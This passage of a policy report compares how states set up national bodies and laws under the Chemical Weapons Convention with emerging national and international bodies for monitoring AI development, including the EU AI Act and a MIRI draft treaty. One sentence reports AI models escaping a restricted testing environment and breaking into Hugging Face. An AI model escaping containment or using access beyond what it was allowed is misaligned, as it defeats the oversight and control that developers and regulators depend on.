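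This argument is partly circular. The OPCW learns about industry from declarations, which countries without a law are least able to produce. A plant that nobody has the power to ask about will not appear on the list. Still, large chemical works are hard to hide, and probably few of the 48 parties that lack complete laws and sent nothing for 2024 have an unnoticed Schedule 2 plant. Small importers and warehouses are much easier to miss.

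The stronger reply is that traffickers need only a port and a company address. If they can choose among countries, the weakest law matters more than the average one. Nobody knows how often traffickers use countries with weak laws, partly because those countries are the least able to detect it.

So the lack of these laws probably does little harm to inspections of declared plants, and more to trade controls and criminal investigations. A government with few officials could reasonably start with the bans, penalties, and import and export rules, and leave detailed industrial regulations until it has a chemical industry.

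### The money runs short in 2026

The OPCW was short of money in late 2026. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces a September letter to the US Secretary of State from Greg Koblenz and 18 other weapons experts. They wrote that the United States, the largest contributor, had not paid the $17 million it owed for the year, about a fifth of the OPCW's budget. The OPCW's financial advisers had warned that it might have to cancel or postpone routine work such as inspections, possibly from mid-August.

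By mid-October the United States had paid about 20% of its dues for 2026, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian agency's summary of a Washington Post story. The rest had not arrived by late November. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The destruction of chemical munitions in Syria was also at risk. Dallafior warned that operations might stop from 1 January, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

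None of these accounts mentions legal assistance, but the Secretariat probably can't protect it completely while pausing operations. The OPCW had planned a regional conference in 2026 for Latin American and Caribbean countries without complete laws, like the one it held for 23 African countries in 2025. Such meetings need travel money and can be postponed without missing any treaty deadline. Voluntary contributions, such as the European Union's, may allow some of them to go ahead.

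The yearly count of laws may also become less reliable. The OPCW suggests that more parties now answer its requests because its staff send reminders and ask about earlier answers. With fewer staff to write to parties and read their replies, the Secretariat would probably have to carry over more entries from earlier years.

Inspections are the main independent check on what governments declare, and their number had already fallen before the autumn. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for "restoring 241 industry inspections". With fewer inspections, the OPCW depends more on what governments report, so it matters more whether those governments have the legal power to make firms tell them the truth.

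## Why offices were set up sooner than laws

In October 2005, 27 parties had no National Authority. By July 2025 all 27 had named one, but only 12 had a complete law. Six had a partial law and nine had reported none, according to the OPCW. Twenty-one of the 27 named their National Authority within about a year. They included Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea, Suriname and Turkmenistan, which had gone without one since the Convention took effect in 1997. Eight of the 21 still had no law in 2025.

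### What an office takes and what a law takes

A minister can name a National Authority by giving the job to an existing department and writing to the OPCW. Even a new body may need only a decree. In Cambodia, the king promulgated the decree creating the authority less than two months after the cabinet adopted it. Politics can delay these steps too. Officials from Cape Verde told the OPCW that they would have named their authority in 2005 if general elections had not delayed them.

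Passing a law takes many more steps, and the OPCW's 2005 report on the plan of action describes the usual ones. In many countries the responsible ministry must first ask the cabinet for permission to start drafting, and government lawyers then write the bill from the ministry's instructions. In others the ministry writes the bill itself, and the cabinet can reject it or send it back. Other ministries, and sometimes the public, comment on the bill. It then competes with other bills for time in parliament, and the competition is worst in countries in political transition, which have many laws to rewrite at once. After the bill passes, officials may still have to write regulations before they can control any shipments.

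Someone can delay the bill at each of these stages, and an election can send it back to the beginning, as happened in Uganda.

The countries that joined the Convention after the Conference adopted the plan of action followed the same order. By October 2005 there were 19, not counting Afghanistan, which joined on the day the plan was adopted. Seven had named an authority, one had reported some implementing measures, and none had a complete law. All had been members for two years or less, so these figures show which step came first, but not which countries would eventually complete both steps.

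Part of the gap comes from how the OPCW counts. Any ministry that a government names counts as an office, even if it has no legal powers or budget for the work, whereas a complete law has to cover all seven initial measures. If partial laws counted, 166 parties would have had a law in July 2025, and the gap with the 192 that had an office would shrink from 62 parties to 26. A stricter test for offices would narrow it further, since the OPCW warned in 2005 that simply naming a ministry as the contact point had generally proved inadequate.

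### The reasons governments gave

The OPCW described the causes of delay in 2005 and again in 2025. The last column of the table classifies each cause as incapacity (the government cannot pass the law), low priority (it could, but does other things first) or unwillingness (somebody with influence does not want the law).

| | Reported in 2005 | Reported in 2025 | Probable kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | No experienced drafters, or none with time | Too few experts to draft the law | Incapacity |
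| Upheaval | War, natural disasters, economic trouble | | Incapacity |
| Staff and records | High turnover, offices without a budget | High turnover, lost knowledge | Incapacity or low priority |
| Politics | Elections, full parliamentary calendars | Elections, then new policymakers to persuade | Low priority or incapacity |
| Coordination | Ministries and senior officials unaware of the requirements | Ministries that disagree, or do not coordinate | Low priority or unwillingness |
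| Attention | Little domestic support, especially in countries with no weapons or industry | Other issues more pressing | Low priority |

The sorting is uncertain because the same complaint can have different causes. A drafter who has no time is working on another bill that somebody judged more important. An office may lose its staff because the country has few chemists and lawyers, or because the ministry never gave it permanent posts. Elections are an obstacle, but most parliaments pass many laws between them.

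Neither report lists unwillingness as a reason, but the reasons come largely from the governments themselves, and a government that does not want the law is unlikely to admit it. A "lack of agreement" between ministries might mean that one ministry is blocking the bill. Some governments gave no reason in 2005, and 18 of the 27 parties without a law did not answer the Secretariat's letter in 2025. Any of the three explanations could apply to these governments.

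The OPCW attributes the incomplete laws of some western parties to low priority. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino all answered the 2025 letter, and Iceland and San Marino have drafts under consideration. Andorra and San Marino are tiny and have few officials to spare, but Liechtenstein and Monaco are also tiny and have complete laws. Liechtenstein's customs union with Switzerland may have made its task easier. Bahrain, Brunei and Kuwait are also rich and have only partial laws. The United States has more lawyers than any of these countries, but political disputes delayed its law in the 1990s.

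A shortage of legal drafters is a more plausible cause among poorer countries, but the OPCW's lists suggest that it is rarely the only one. In October 2005, 69 parties had reported no law. Since the start of the plan of action, the Secretariat had commented on drafts from 40 of them or helped to write one. By July 2025, 19 of those 40 had a complete law (48%), compared with 13 of the other 29 (45%). The similar rates don't show that the help was useless, since some of the 29 had received help before the plan and others received it later. But 12 of the 40, including Jamaica, Kenya and Malawi, still had no law twenty years after working on a draft with the Secretariat, so the lack of a first draft cannot be what held them back.

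The OPCW concluded in 2005 that help raises the level of implementation "only if that State Party is fully committed to following through". Low priority therefore looks like the most common cause, often combined with a shortage of staff. In a country with no chemical weapons and no chemical plants, a minister gains almost nothing by spending scarce parliamentary time on the bill.

### The managerial view

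In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out what is now called the managerial view. They assume that states tend to keep their treaties, but concede that nobody can prove this. Anyone compiling statistics on compliance would have to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They prefer their assumption to the opposite one, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, because they find it more useful for improving compliance.

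They give several reasons why it is plausible that governments tend to comply with treaties they have joined. Weighing the pros and cons of every treaty again takes effort, so governments usually follow the rule they have already accepted. Officials who want to break it have to win an argument against colleagues who would rather follow it. Governments also need not join a treaty that goes against their interests, and their ministries may come to see those interests differently as they bargain with each other during negotiations.

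Chayes and Chayes also hold that most breaches are not deliberate. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) rejects this managerial view but summarises its explanations for breaches: ambiguous treaties, states with limited capacity, and social or economic changes that governments cannot control. The remedies proposed under the managerial view are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also argue that a treaty does not need perfect compliance, only a level its members find acceptable given the interests at stake.

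If this is right, most parties without laws either lack the means to pass them or misunderstand what the Convention requires. Help and publicity should then gradually lead these parties to pass the missing laws, and penalties should add little.

The argument that countries comply out of routine works poorly for a duty to legislate. A country with no chemical weapons obeys the ban on them by carrying on as before, and anyone who wants to build some has to persuade the rest of the government. But the same country meets its duty to legislate under Article VII only after several institutions have acted. Until then it remains in breach, so an official who doesn't want the law can block it by waiting. Naming an office takes only one decision, and routine then helps to keep the office going.

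The argument from negotiation is also weaker for many of the states that joined late. Chayes and Chayes illustrate it with the United States, where a dozen agencies may haggle over a treaty before the country signs it. A small state that joins years later may never have had this debate. In 2005 the OPCW reported that many governments had to explain the Convention to their own ministries before they could begin drafting laws.

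### The enforcement view

Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but they think this is weak evidence about whether penalties matter, because governments choose which treaties to make and may choose ones that are easy to keep. They compare this to a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals, then hears few wrong notes at the concert. The board member might conclude that rehearsals are a waste of money, when the orchestra has switched to easier pieces.

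To allow for this, they measure the "depth" of a treaty, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty offers larger benefits if everyone complies, but it also makes cheating more tempting. They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% if they had no agreement. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a number of periods, and both lose the benefits of the treaty. Cheating does not pay as long as

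gain from cheating once ≤ loss per period of punishment × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ)

where *n* is the number of punishment periods and *d* is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. With *d* at 0.95, the sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods and 19 for a punishment that never ends. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefits of the treaty.

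If the enforcement view is right, countries that face no penalties under Article VII will set up an office, which is easy, and neglect to pass laws, which is harder. This is roughly what happened. But the tariff model only partly fits, because countries can answer a tariff with a tariff, whereas no country would respond to Kenya's lack of a law by dropping its own ban on chemical weapons. The penalty would have to be something else, such as the loss of a vote, money or trade.

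The temptation also differs, because all that a country without a chemical industry gains from lacking a law is being spared the effort of passing one. Suppose that effort counts as a loss of one unit to the government, once, and that going without the law brings a smaller loss every year. With *d* at 0.95, the law is worth passing as soon as the yearly loss exceeds one nineteenth of a unit. If ministers expect to be out of office soon and count next year's losses at only half, the yearly loss would have to be as large as the one-time loss from passing the law. So even a mild penalty might move a stable government that is able to legislate. It would have less effect on a short-lived government, and none on a country whose parliament cannot meet.

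### How the two views fit the record

The jump in the number of offices after November 2005 fits both theories. The Director-General wrote to the late governments that month, and wrote again before the deadline in May 2006 to those that had made little progress. Most of the late governments then named an authority without any penalty, as the managerial view would predict. Believers in enforcement can reply that an office costs so little that a reminder was enough. They can add that the OPCW decision of 2005 left open "appropriate measures", so governments could not rule out a penalty.

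Laws are a better test than offices because they are harder to put in place. In the same year, with similar letters and the same vague threat, the number of offices rose by 25 but the number of complete laws rose by only 13. After two more decades of help, about a third of the parties still lack a complete law. This is hard to reconcile with a simple managerial account in which help and publicity are enough.

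The enforcement view does not explain well which countries are late to pass laws. The Convention asks the most of countries with large chemical industries, so if the depth of its demands were the main obstacle, these countries should be the furthest behind. Yet nearly all of those that declare plants for scheduled chemicals have complete laws. This does not fully refute the view, because these countries also tend to have more officials, and their companies may want competitors abroad to face the same rules.

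Misunderstanding, one of the managerial causes, explains some of the partial laws. In 2005 the OPCW found that governments readily saw why they should criminalize chemical weapons, but often did not see why they needed other rules, such as those against the spread of chemicals that could be used to make the weapons. Many of the partial laws in place in 2025 lack such rules.

For many countries, help without penalties was not enough to get the missing laws passed. Penalties might not have worked either. The Conference did not adopt the American proposal of 2005, so nobody has tested penalties for missing laws under the Convention.

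### Syria lost its vote for something else

The OPCW has suspended a member's rights only once, when it acted against Syria for possessing and using chemical weapons. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to meet several demands, which included declaring its chemical weapons production facilities and settling the open questions about its original declaration, according to HSToday. Syria did not meet the demands, and in April 2021 France put forward a motion on behalf of 46 countries to suspend its rights, citing gas attacks in 2017 and Syria's failure to declare its weapons. The Conference adopted the motion by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, the Oman Observer reported. Russia, China and Iran voted against it.

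The suspension lasted more than five years and did not make Bashar al-Assad's government comply. Cooperation improved only after that government fell in December 2024. In November 2025 the Conference authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights, stating that this "does not create any precedent" (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Council restored them on 9 July 2026, by consensus according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026). Qatar had drafted the decision, and 66 other countries sponsored it. AFP's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria* (2026) reports that the OPCW cited "concrete steps" by the new government to get rid of the old stockpile.

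In July 2025 Syria also had only a draft implementing law. But this was not the ground for its suspension, and the Conference's decision of November 2025 does not mention it. Like Tuvalu and Jamaica, Syria was not penalized under the Convention for lacking a law.

The Syrian case shows that the Conference can take away a member's vote when the breach is grave enough. Doing this over missing laws would be much harder, because the 63 parties without a complete law are almost a third of the membership. Even if every party voted, those 63 would be only two votes short of blocking a two-thirds majority. The penalty might also give them little reason to act. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic", and a small state that rarely sends a delegation to The Hague would lose even less.

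Syria is weak evidence against penalties in general, though, because its government had gassed its own citizens and had much to hide. Most countries without a law could pass one without giving up anything they value.

### Wildlife: a ban on trade

Some other international regimes do tie funding or penalties to whether countries set up domestic institutions. The closest parallel to Article VII is CITES, the treaty that regulates trade in endangered animals and plants. Each party must name a Management Authority to issue permits and a Scientific Authority to advise it, and must have laws to punish illegal trade.

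Since 1992 the CITES secretariat has checked these laws against four minimum requirements under its National Legislation Project. A law must designate the two authorities, prohibit trade that breaks the treaty, penalise such trade, and allow officials to confiscate the goods. The secretariat puts laws that generally meet all four requirements in Category 1, and weaker ones in Categories 2 and 3. If a party makes too little progress, the treaty's Standing Committee can recommend that other members stop commercial trade with it in species CITES covers. Fiji, an exporter of coral, passed its Endangered and Protected Species Act in 2002 after such a recommendation.

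In the early 2020s only a little over half of the CITES parties were in Category 1, and the 2004 recommendations to suspend trade with Djibouti, Mauritania and Somalia were still in force. That share is lower than the 67% of parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention that have all the initial measures, although the two tests differ and CITES checks the texts more directly. A trade ban puts little pressure on a country that exports very little wildlife. Djibouti has a complete law on chemical weapons, so a general inability to legislate can hardly explain its long delay under CITES.

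The Chemical Weapons Convention has trade restrictions too, but they apply to countries outside the treaty, so they give governments a reason to join. Once a country has joined, it can buy Schedule 2 chemicals from other members whether or not it has passed a law implementing the treaty. Members could in principle restrict sales to members without laws, but the restrictions would fall on factories that make ink, dyes and flame-proof materials, and would barely affect countries with no such factories.

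### The ozone layer: money for offices

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, pays for the offices that carry it out. Since the early 1990s, its Multilateral Fund has supported national ozone units in more than 140 developing countries. The units collect data, help firms switch to alternatives and work with customs. The whole programme has cost over $4 billion, and most of the money goes towards replacing the chemicals in factories and equipment.

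For more than a decade, the Fund has also required confirmation that a country has an enforceable system of licences and quotas for importing HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, before paying out further grants for phasing them out. Nearly all parties to the Protocol now have import and export licensing for the main ozone-depleting chemicals. By contrast, the OPCW found in 2005 that governments had often set aside no money for their National Authorities.

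This suggests that steady funding can keep small offices running and get them the rules they need. But an ozone unit has advantages that a National Authority lacks. It has regular work, because almost every country imports refrigerators and air conditioners, and it brings in grants that firms and other ministries want. In many countries officials can also create import licences by regulation under an existing environmental or customs law, whereas a National Authority needs a criminal statute that covers citizens abroad, which parliament usually has to pass.

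### Money laundering: a public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The standards require both laws and institutions, including a financial intelligence unit that receives reports from banks. Evaluators visit each country and judge both its laws and how well its system works. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", agrees an action plan with them, and removes them once a further visit confirms that they have carried it out.

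Being listed by the FATF can cost a country money because banks and investors may become more cautious about it, though the FATF itself does not fine anyone. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

Iceland was put on the grey list in October 2019 and left it a year later, but in July 2025 it still had only a partial law on chemical weapons. The Bahamas, Barbados, Jamaica and Mozambique had reported no chemical weapons law by then. All four were put on the grey list between 2018 and 2022, and had completed their action plans and left it by October 2025. In each country, the same parliament and much the same pool of lawyers were available for both the action plan and the chemical weapons law, so incapacity alone cannot explain why only the action plan was finished.

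The comparison is not perfectly fair, because finance ministries and central banks have more influence than a two-person National Authority, and countries can get a lot of outside help with financial reform. Pressure also has limits, since a penalty mostly adds to a state's troubles when the state barely functions. Haiti was put on the grey list in 2021 and was still there in October 2025, and it has no chemical weapons law either.

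Better laws do not guarantee better enforcement. In 2022 the Financial Action Task Force reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many were still not using them effectively.

The OPCW could copy the FATF's public list more easily than it could reproduce the consequences of being listed. It already names the parties without complete laws every year, and banks and chemical suppliers seem to take little notice. A bank has reason to worry about a country with weak controls on money laundering, because regulators may fine the bank itself. A firm that sells solvents to Jamaica faces no comparable risk from Jamaica's lack of a chemical weapons act. The FATF can also list countries more easily, because most of those it lists are not members and have no vote on the decision.

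## National bodies for monitoring AI so far

No treaty in force makes governments track AI development the way the Chemical Weapons Convention makes them track chemicals, but parts of such a system exist. The European Union requires its 27 members to name national AI authorities, a few governments run institutes that test AI models, and researchers have drafted treaties that would require a monitoring body in every member country.

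### What a monitoring body would do

Developers make an AI model in a training run, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Engineers measure the processing power this takes, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, has described in detail how governments might monitor its development. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, with an international Coalition Technical Body to coordinate the monitoring. The table's information comes largely from that draft, but the legal powers and staff are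 mostly inferred from the tasks.

| Task | Information needed | Legal powers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register large computing facilities | Location, number, type and serial numbers of chips, and how they connect | Make owners and chip sellers report, and punish concealment | Data-centre engineers, clerks, investigators |
| Receive reports of large training runs | Planned FLOP, training code and data | Require notice before a run, and stop a run | Machine-learning engineers |
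| Test models | The model, including copies saved during training | Demand access before release | Evaluation researchers, experts on hacking and biology |
| Inspect sites | Chip inventories, power and network readings, records of what the chips ran | Enter private sites and bring in foreign inspectors | Technical inspectors |
| Protect trade secrets | A log of who has seen which code and data | Punish leaks | Security staff, lawyers |
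| Report to the international body | All of the above, plus planned movements of chips | Send company data abroad | A liaison office |

The register would probably be the biggest job at first. Under the draft, a country must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could apply to a well-funded university department as well as a commercial data centre. The first register is due 120 days after the treaty takes effect and must be updated at least every 90 days. A country must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even between two sites within the country. By comparison, a national authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention sends most of its figures to The Hague once or twice a year.

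Foreign governments could find the largest data centres without much help. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate those with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For small clusters, the coalition would depend on domestic officials. Without a law empowering them to demand sales records from chip distributors, question technicians and call in the police, these officials could only ask for cooperation.

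The draft requires a report of any training run above 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week. The Coalition Technical Body must receive the report, with all the training code and data, before the run starts. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same chips about two years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps both thresholds. If a government discovers an undeclared run above the thresholds, it must report it and halt it. It therefore needs engineers who can tell whether a company's estimate of its training compute is plausible, and a law that lets them shut down computers the government doesn't own.

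Site inspection takes a lot of people. As a precedent for continuous monitoring of private facilities, Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. A country that did the same at 50 computing sites would need 100 inspectors, plus staff to read code and test models. Cameras and power meters could replace some of the inspectors. The draft also calls for inspectors to be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, so someone would have to meet them and get them into the site.

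The draft relies more on the international body for testing. That body can ask for copies of a model during training and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. A small country might be content with that, but one that wanted to check the results itself would have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can do the work.

Companies will worry about their secrets. The draft bars inspectors from taking data out of a training facility. It lets the coalition's staff see sensitive material only under supervision, and requires a log of who looked at what. But the Coalition Technical Body shares information on declared runs with the United States and China, whose companies may compete with the one under inspection. Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information could leak during verification. A national body would have to persuade firms that it can keep their secrets, even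 though it would pass some of their information to rival governments.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), many proposed ways of verifying an AI agreement start with a claim by the country being checked, which then gives others enough access to test the claim. In practice, a domestic body would prepare most of these claims. If that body cannot make companies answer its questions, the government may file an incomplete register in good faith, much as a government without a chemical weapons law may file incomplete trade figures. Some other methods do not assume that the country is telling the truth, so they would help when a government does not know the facts as well as when it is lying.

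### Where the computing capacity is

Much of this work would fall on a few countries. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu counted 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025, about one in six. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a similar census that divides the world into three groups. The "Compute North" has enough capacity to develop AI, the "Compute South" can mainly run models others have built, and the "Compute Desert" has no meaningful capacity.

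These counts cover chips that customers can rent from public cloud services. They leave out company clusters that are closed to customers, and most government and university supercomputers. The census is also meant to find substantial capacity, whereas MIRI's threshold is half a million dollars' worth of chips. Under a treaty with that threshold, many more than 32 countries, including some in the "desert", would probably have chips to register.

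A country that hosts chips may not control them either. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration* points out that control also depends on who owns the hardware and who supplies it. If an American company runs a data centre in another country, the local authority can enter the building, but the records of what the chips did may be at the company's head office in the United States.

Chips are also easier to move than a chemical plant. A country with no AI industry could still be a storage site or transit port for them, like the port where the drums of thiodiglycol waited for a ship.

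### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit training runs. Under Article 26, each party must establish or designate at least one effective mechanism to oversee compliance. The mechanism must be independent and impartial, and have the powers, expertise and resources it needs.

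Article 26 goes further than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does not require a National Authority to be independent or well funded. But the article sets no date, budget or minimum list of powers, so a government could probably satisfy it by giving extra duties to an existing regulator or human rights commission.

Such a body might have limited power over private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Ukraine declared when it signed in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures" with respect to private entities. Under Article 3, a party may do this instead of applying the convention's main obligations to them directly.

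The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and a month later Albania became the 21st signatory. All the G7 countries have signed. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. No other ratification seems to have followed by early December 2026, so the duty in Article 26 probably binds nobody yet.

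### The EU's deadline for national authorities

The EU's AI Act imposes a stronger duty. Article 70, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, requires every member state to have two kinds of authority, with a deadline of 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI products and acts against those that break the rules. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify such products. The authorities must be independent and have adequate money, staff and technical resources.

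Most EU governments missed the deadline for naming their AI authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that a week before the deadline the majority were behind schedule, and many had announced nothing or had not put their choice into law. The latest full count, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, is from 17 June 2026. By then nine of the 27 members had named both kinds of authority, 12 had named one or published plans, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither. Of the nine, Italy, Slovenia and Finland acted through laws that took effect after the deadline, so at most six countries met it.

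The exact number is uncertain. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark as finished because its law took effect on the day of the deadline. But an August report in the Danish newspaper B.T., *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), states that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor. Perhaps the law did not cover the rules that had just come into force. Other countries have probably finished since June, when Poland's lower house had just passed its bill.

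The AI Act also required member states to publish a list of the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection offices. By June 2026 all 27 had done so. To comply, a government only had to identify bodies that already did this work.

Naming an authority to police AI products took longer, largely because it often needed a law. At least eight of the 12 countries with partial progress had a bill or a draft law pending. Luxembourg introduced its bill in December 2024, and it was still a draft 18 months later. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February 2026, half a year after the deadline, and an early election the year before probably added to the delay. Spain had set up a new AI agency in 2023, but its notifying authority was still waiting for a law in 2026.

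Most of the countries that still had no National Authority for chemicals in October 2005 named one within about a year. The EU's members have far more lawyers and money, yet ten months after their deadline only a third had finished naming their AI authorities. They were probably slower because a regulator that fines companies needs a legal basis, whereas a ministry can answer letters from The Hague without any new powers. Austria, Belgium and Germany are unlikely to have been late for lack of ability, since all three have complete chemical weapons laws.

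Governments may also have seen little reason to hurry, since a national authority has less to enforce if key rules are not yet in force. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that competitiveness fears had slowed the Act and that the EU had delayed key rules on high-risk systems.

### The Commission's response

Before the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to speed up, according to MLex's *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities*. If a government misses a deadline, the Commission can open an infringement procedure. The procedure starts with a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply, and can end with fines from the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has used it before when governments lacked authorities required by other EU laws.

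| EU law | Authority due | Letters sent | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Governance Act | September 2023 | 2024 | 18 |
| Digital Services Act | February 2024 | April 2024 | 6 |
| Deforestation Regulation | December 2023 | November 2026 | 4 |
| AI Act | August 2025 | None apparent by November 2026 | |

The first two rows come from Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, and the third from EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The Commission took two months to act under one law and almost three years under another, so it could still send a letter about the AI Act. Some countries received letters even though they had named authorities. Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Portugal had chosen their coordinators for the Digital Services Act but had not given them the necessary powers. Bulgaria had named authorities for every product under the Deforestation Regulation except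 rubber.

This is much stronger pressure than anything the OPCW has applied over missing laws. Most governments missed the AI Act's deadline despite the prospect of such a letter.

### The EU's own monitoring body

The national authorities deal with AI products, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The EU has therefore centralised much of the work that a treaty on large training runs would give to each country. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used or will use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would require a report before any run that uses more than a thousandth of that amount.

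Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The team is small for the job. The evaluation unit had 36 people days before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the New York Times counted about 40 in the AI Office's safety unit in September.

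In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the investigation that Uuk summarises, it was unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A monitoring body whose powers begin at release would have the same problem with accidents during development. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

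### AI safety and security institutes

A few other governments have institutes that test advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had much less money; Congress allotted it up to $10 million in 2024. Both tested models by agreement with the companies. In 2025, neither had the legal power to demand access to a model, register data centres or stop a training run.

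The British institute had more experts than the EU's safety unit but depended on companies' goodwill, while the EU has legal powers but few people to use them. Neither covers the whole list of tasks, because testing a model that a company hands over is a different job from finding a computing cluster that its owner has not disclosed.

Ten members founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India announced an institute early in 2025, and China soon afterwards presented a group of existing research organisations as its counterpart. Most countries have no such body. Kenya was the only founder from Africa, and no founder came from Latin America. These two regions contain more than half of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention that lack a complete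 law.

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with AI companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities". It suggests that the network could make test results more accessible to countries in different regions, which would help those that cannot afford to test models themselves.

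The declaration depends on authorities that some signatories have not finished setting up. In June, France and the Netherlands were among the EU members that had still only partly set up their authorities under the AI Act, though the missing ones are for AI products rather than the most advanced models.

### What the draft treaties ask for at home

The closest equivalent to a National Authority in MIRI's draft is in Article IX, which says that "Each Party creates or empowers a domestic agency". This agency keeps in touch with researchers who work near the forbidden areas, penalises those who do forbidden research, and sets up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. Each government must also pass or amend any laws needed to impose the penalties. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for such research, so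 in most countries the agency would have few people to monitor.

| Duty at home | Deadline | Powers that the draft specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Create or empower an agency for research rules | None | Penalties strong enough to deter |
| Pass the laws needed for penalties | None | Left to each country |
| Register large chip clusters | 120 days, then every 90 days | Left to each country |
| Report large training runs | Before each run | Left to each country, but it must be able to halt a run |
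| Monitor "controlled" research | None | Left to each country |

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a deadline for naming a national authority but not for passing the law to implement the treaty. MIRI's draft AI treaty sets neither deadline, but a full register of chips is expected within four months, so in practice a government would need the legal power to question chip owners by then. Scher and colleagues cite the American chemical weapons act of 1998, which was passed late, as a precedent for bringing private industry under a treaty.

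It is also unclear which national body would keep the register. The agency in Article IX deals with research, while the articles on chips and training runs place duties on "each Party" without naming an office. A country could therefore have the agency and still have nobody responsible for data centres.

Under the draft, members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, pay for the coalition's regular budget. Poorer countries would not have to pay for the international body, but the budget article offers no money for their domestic agencies. If either the United States or China fell behind on its payments, the coalition could be in worse trouble than the OPCW was in 2026.

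An earlier version of the article, Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same duty to pass laws. The main difference is that it lets an international agency interview researchers. In the November 2025 version, American and Chinese officials would interview them, and the researchers' own government might sit in. A domestic agency would have to arrange for two foreign powers to question its country's citizens, which a parliament may be less willing to approve than interviews by international civil servants.

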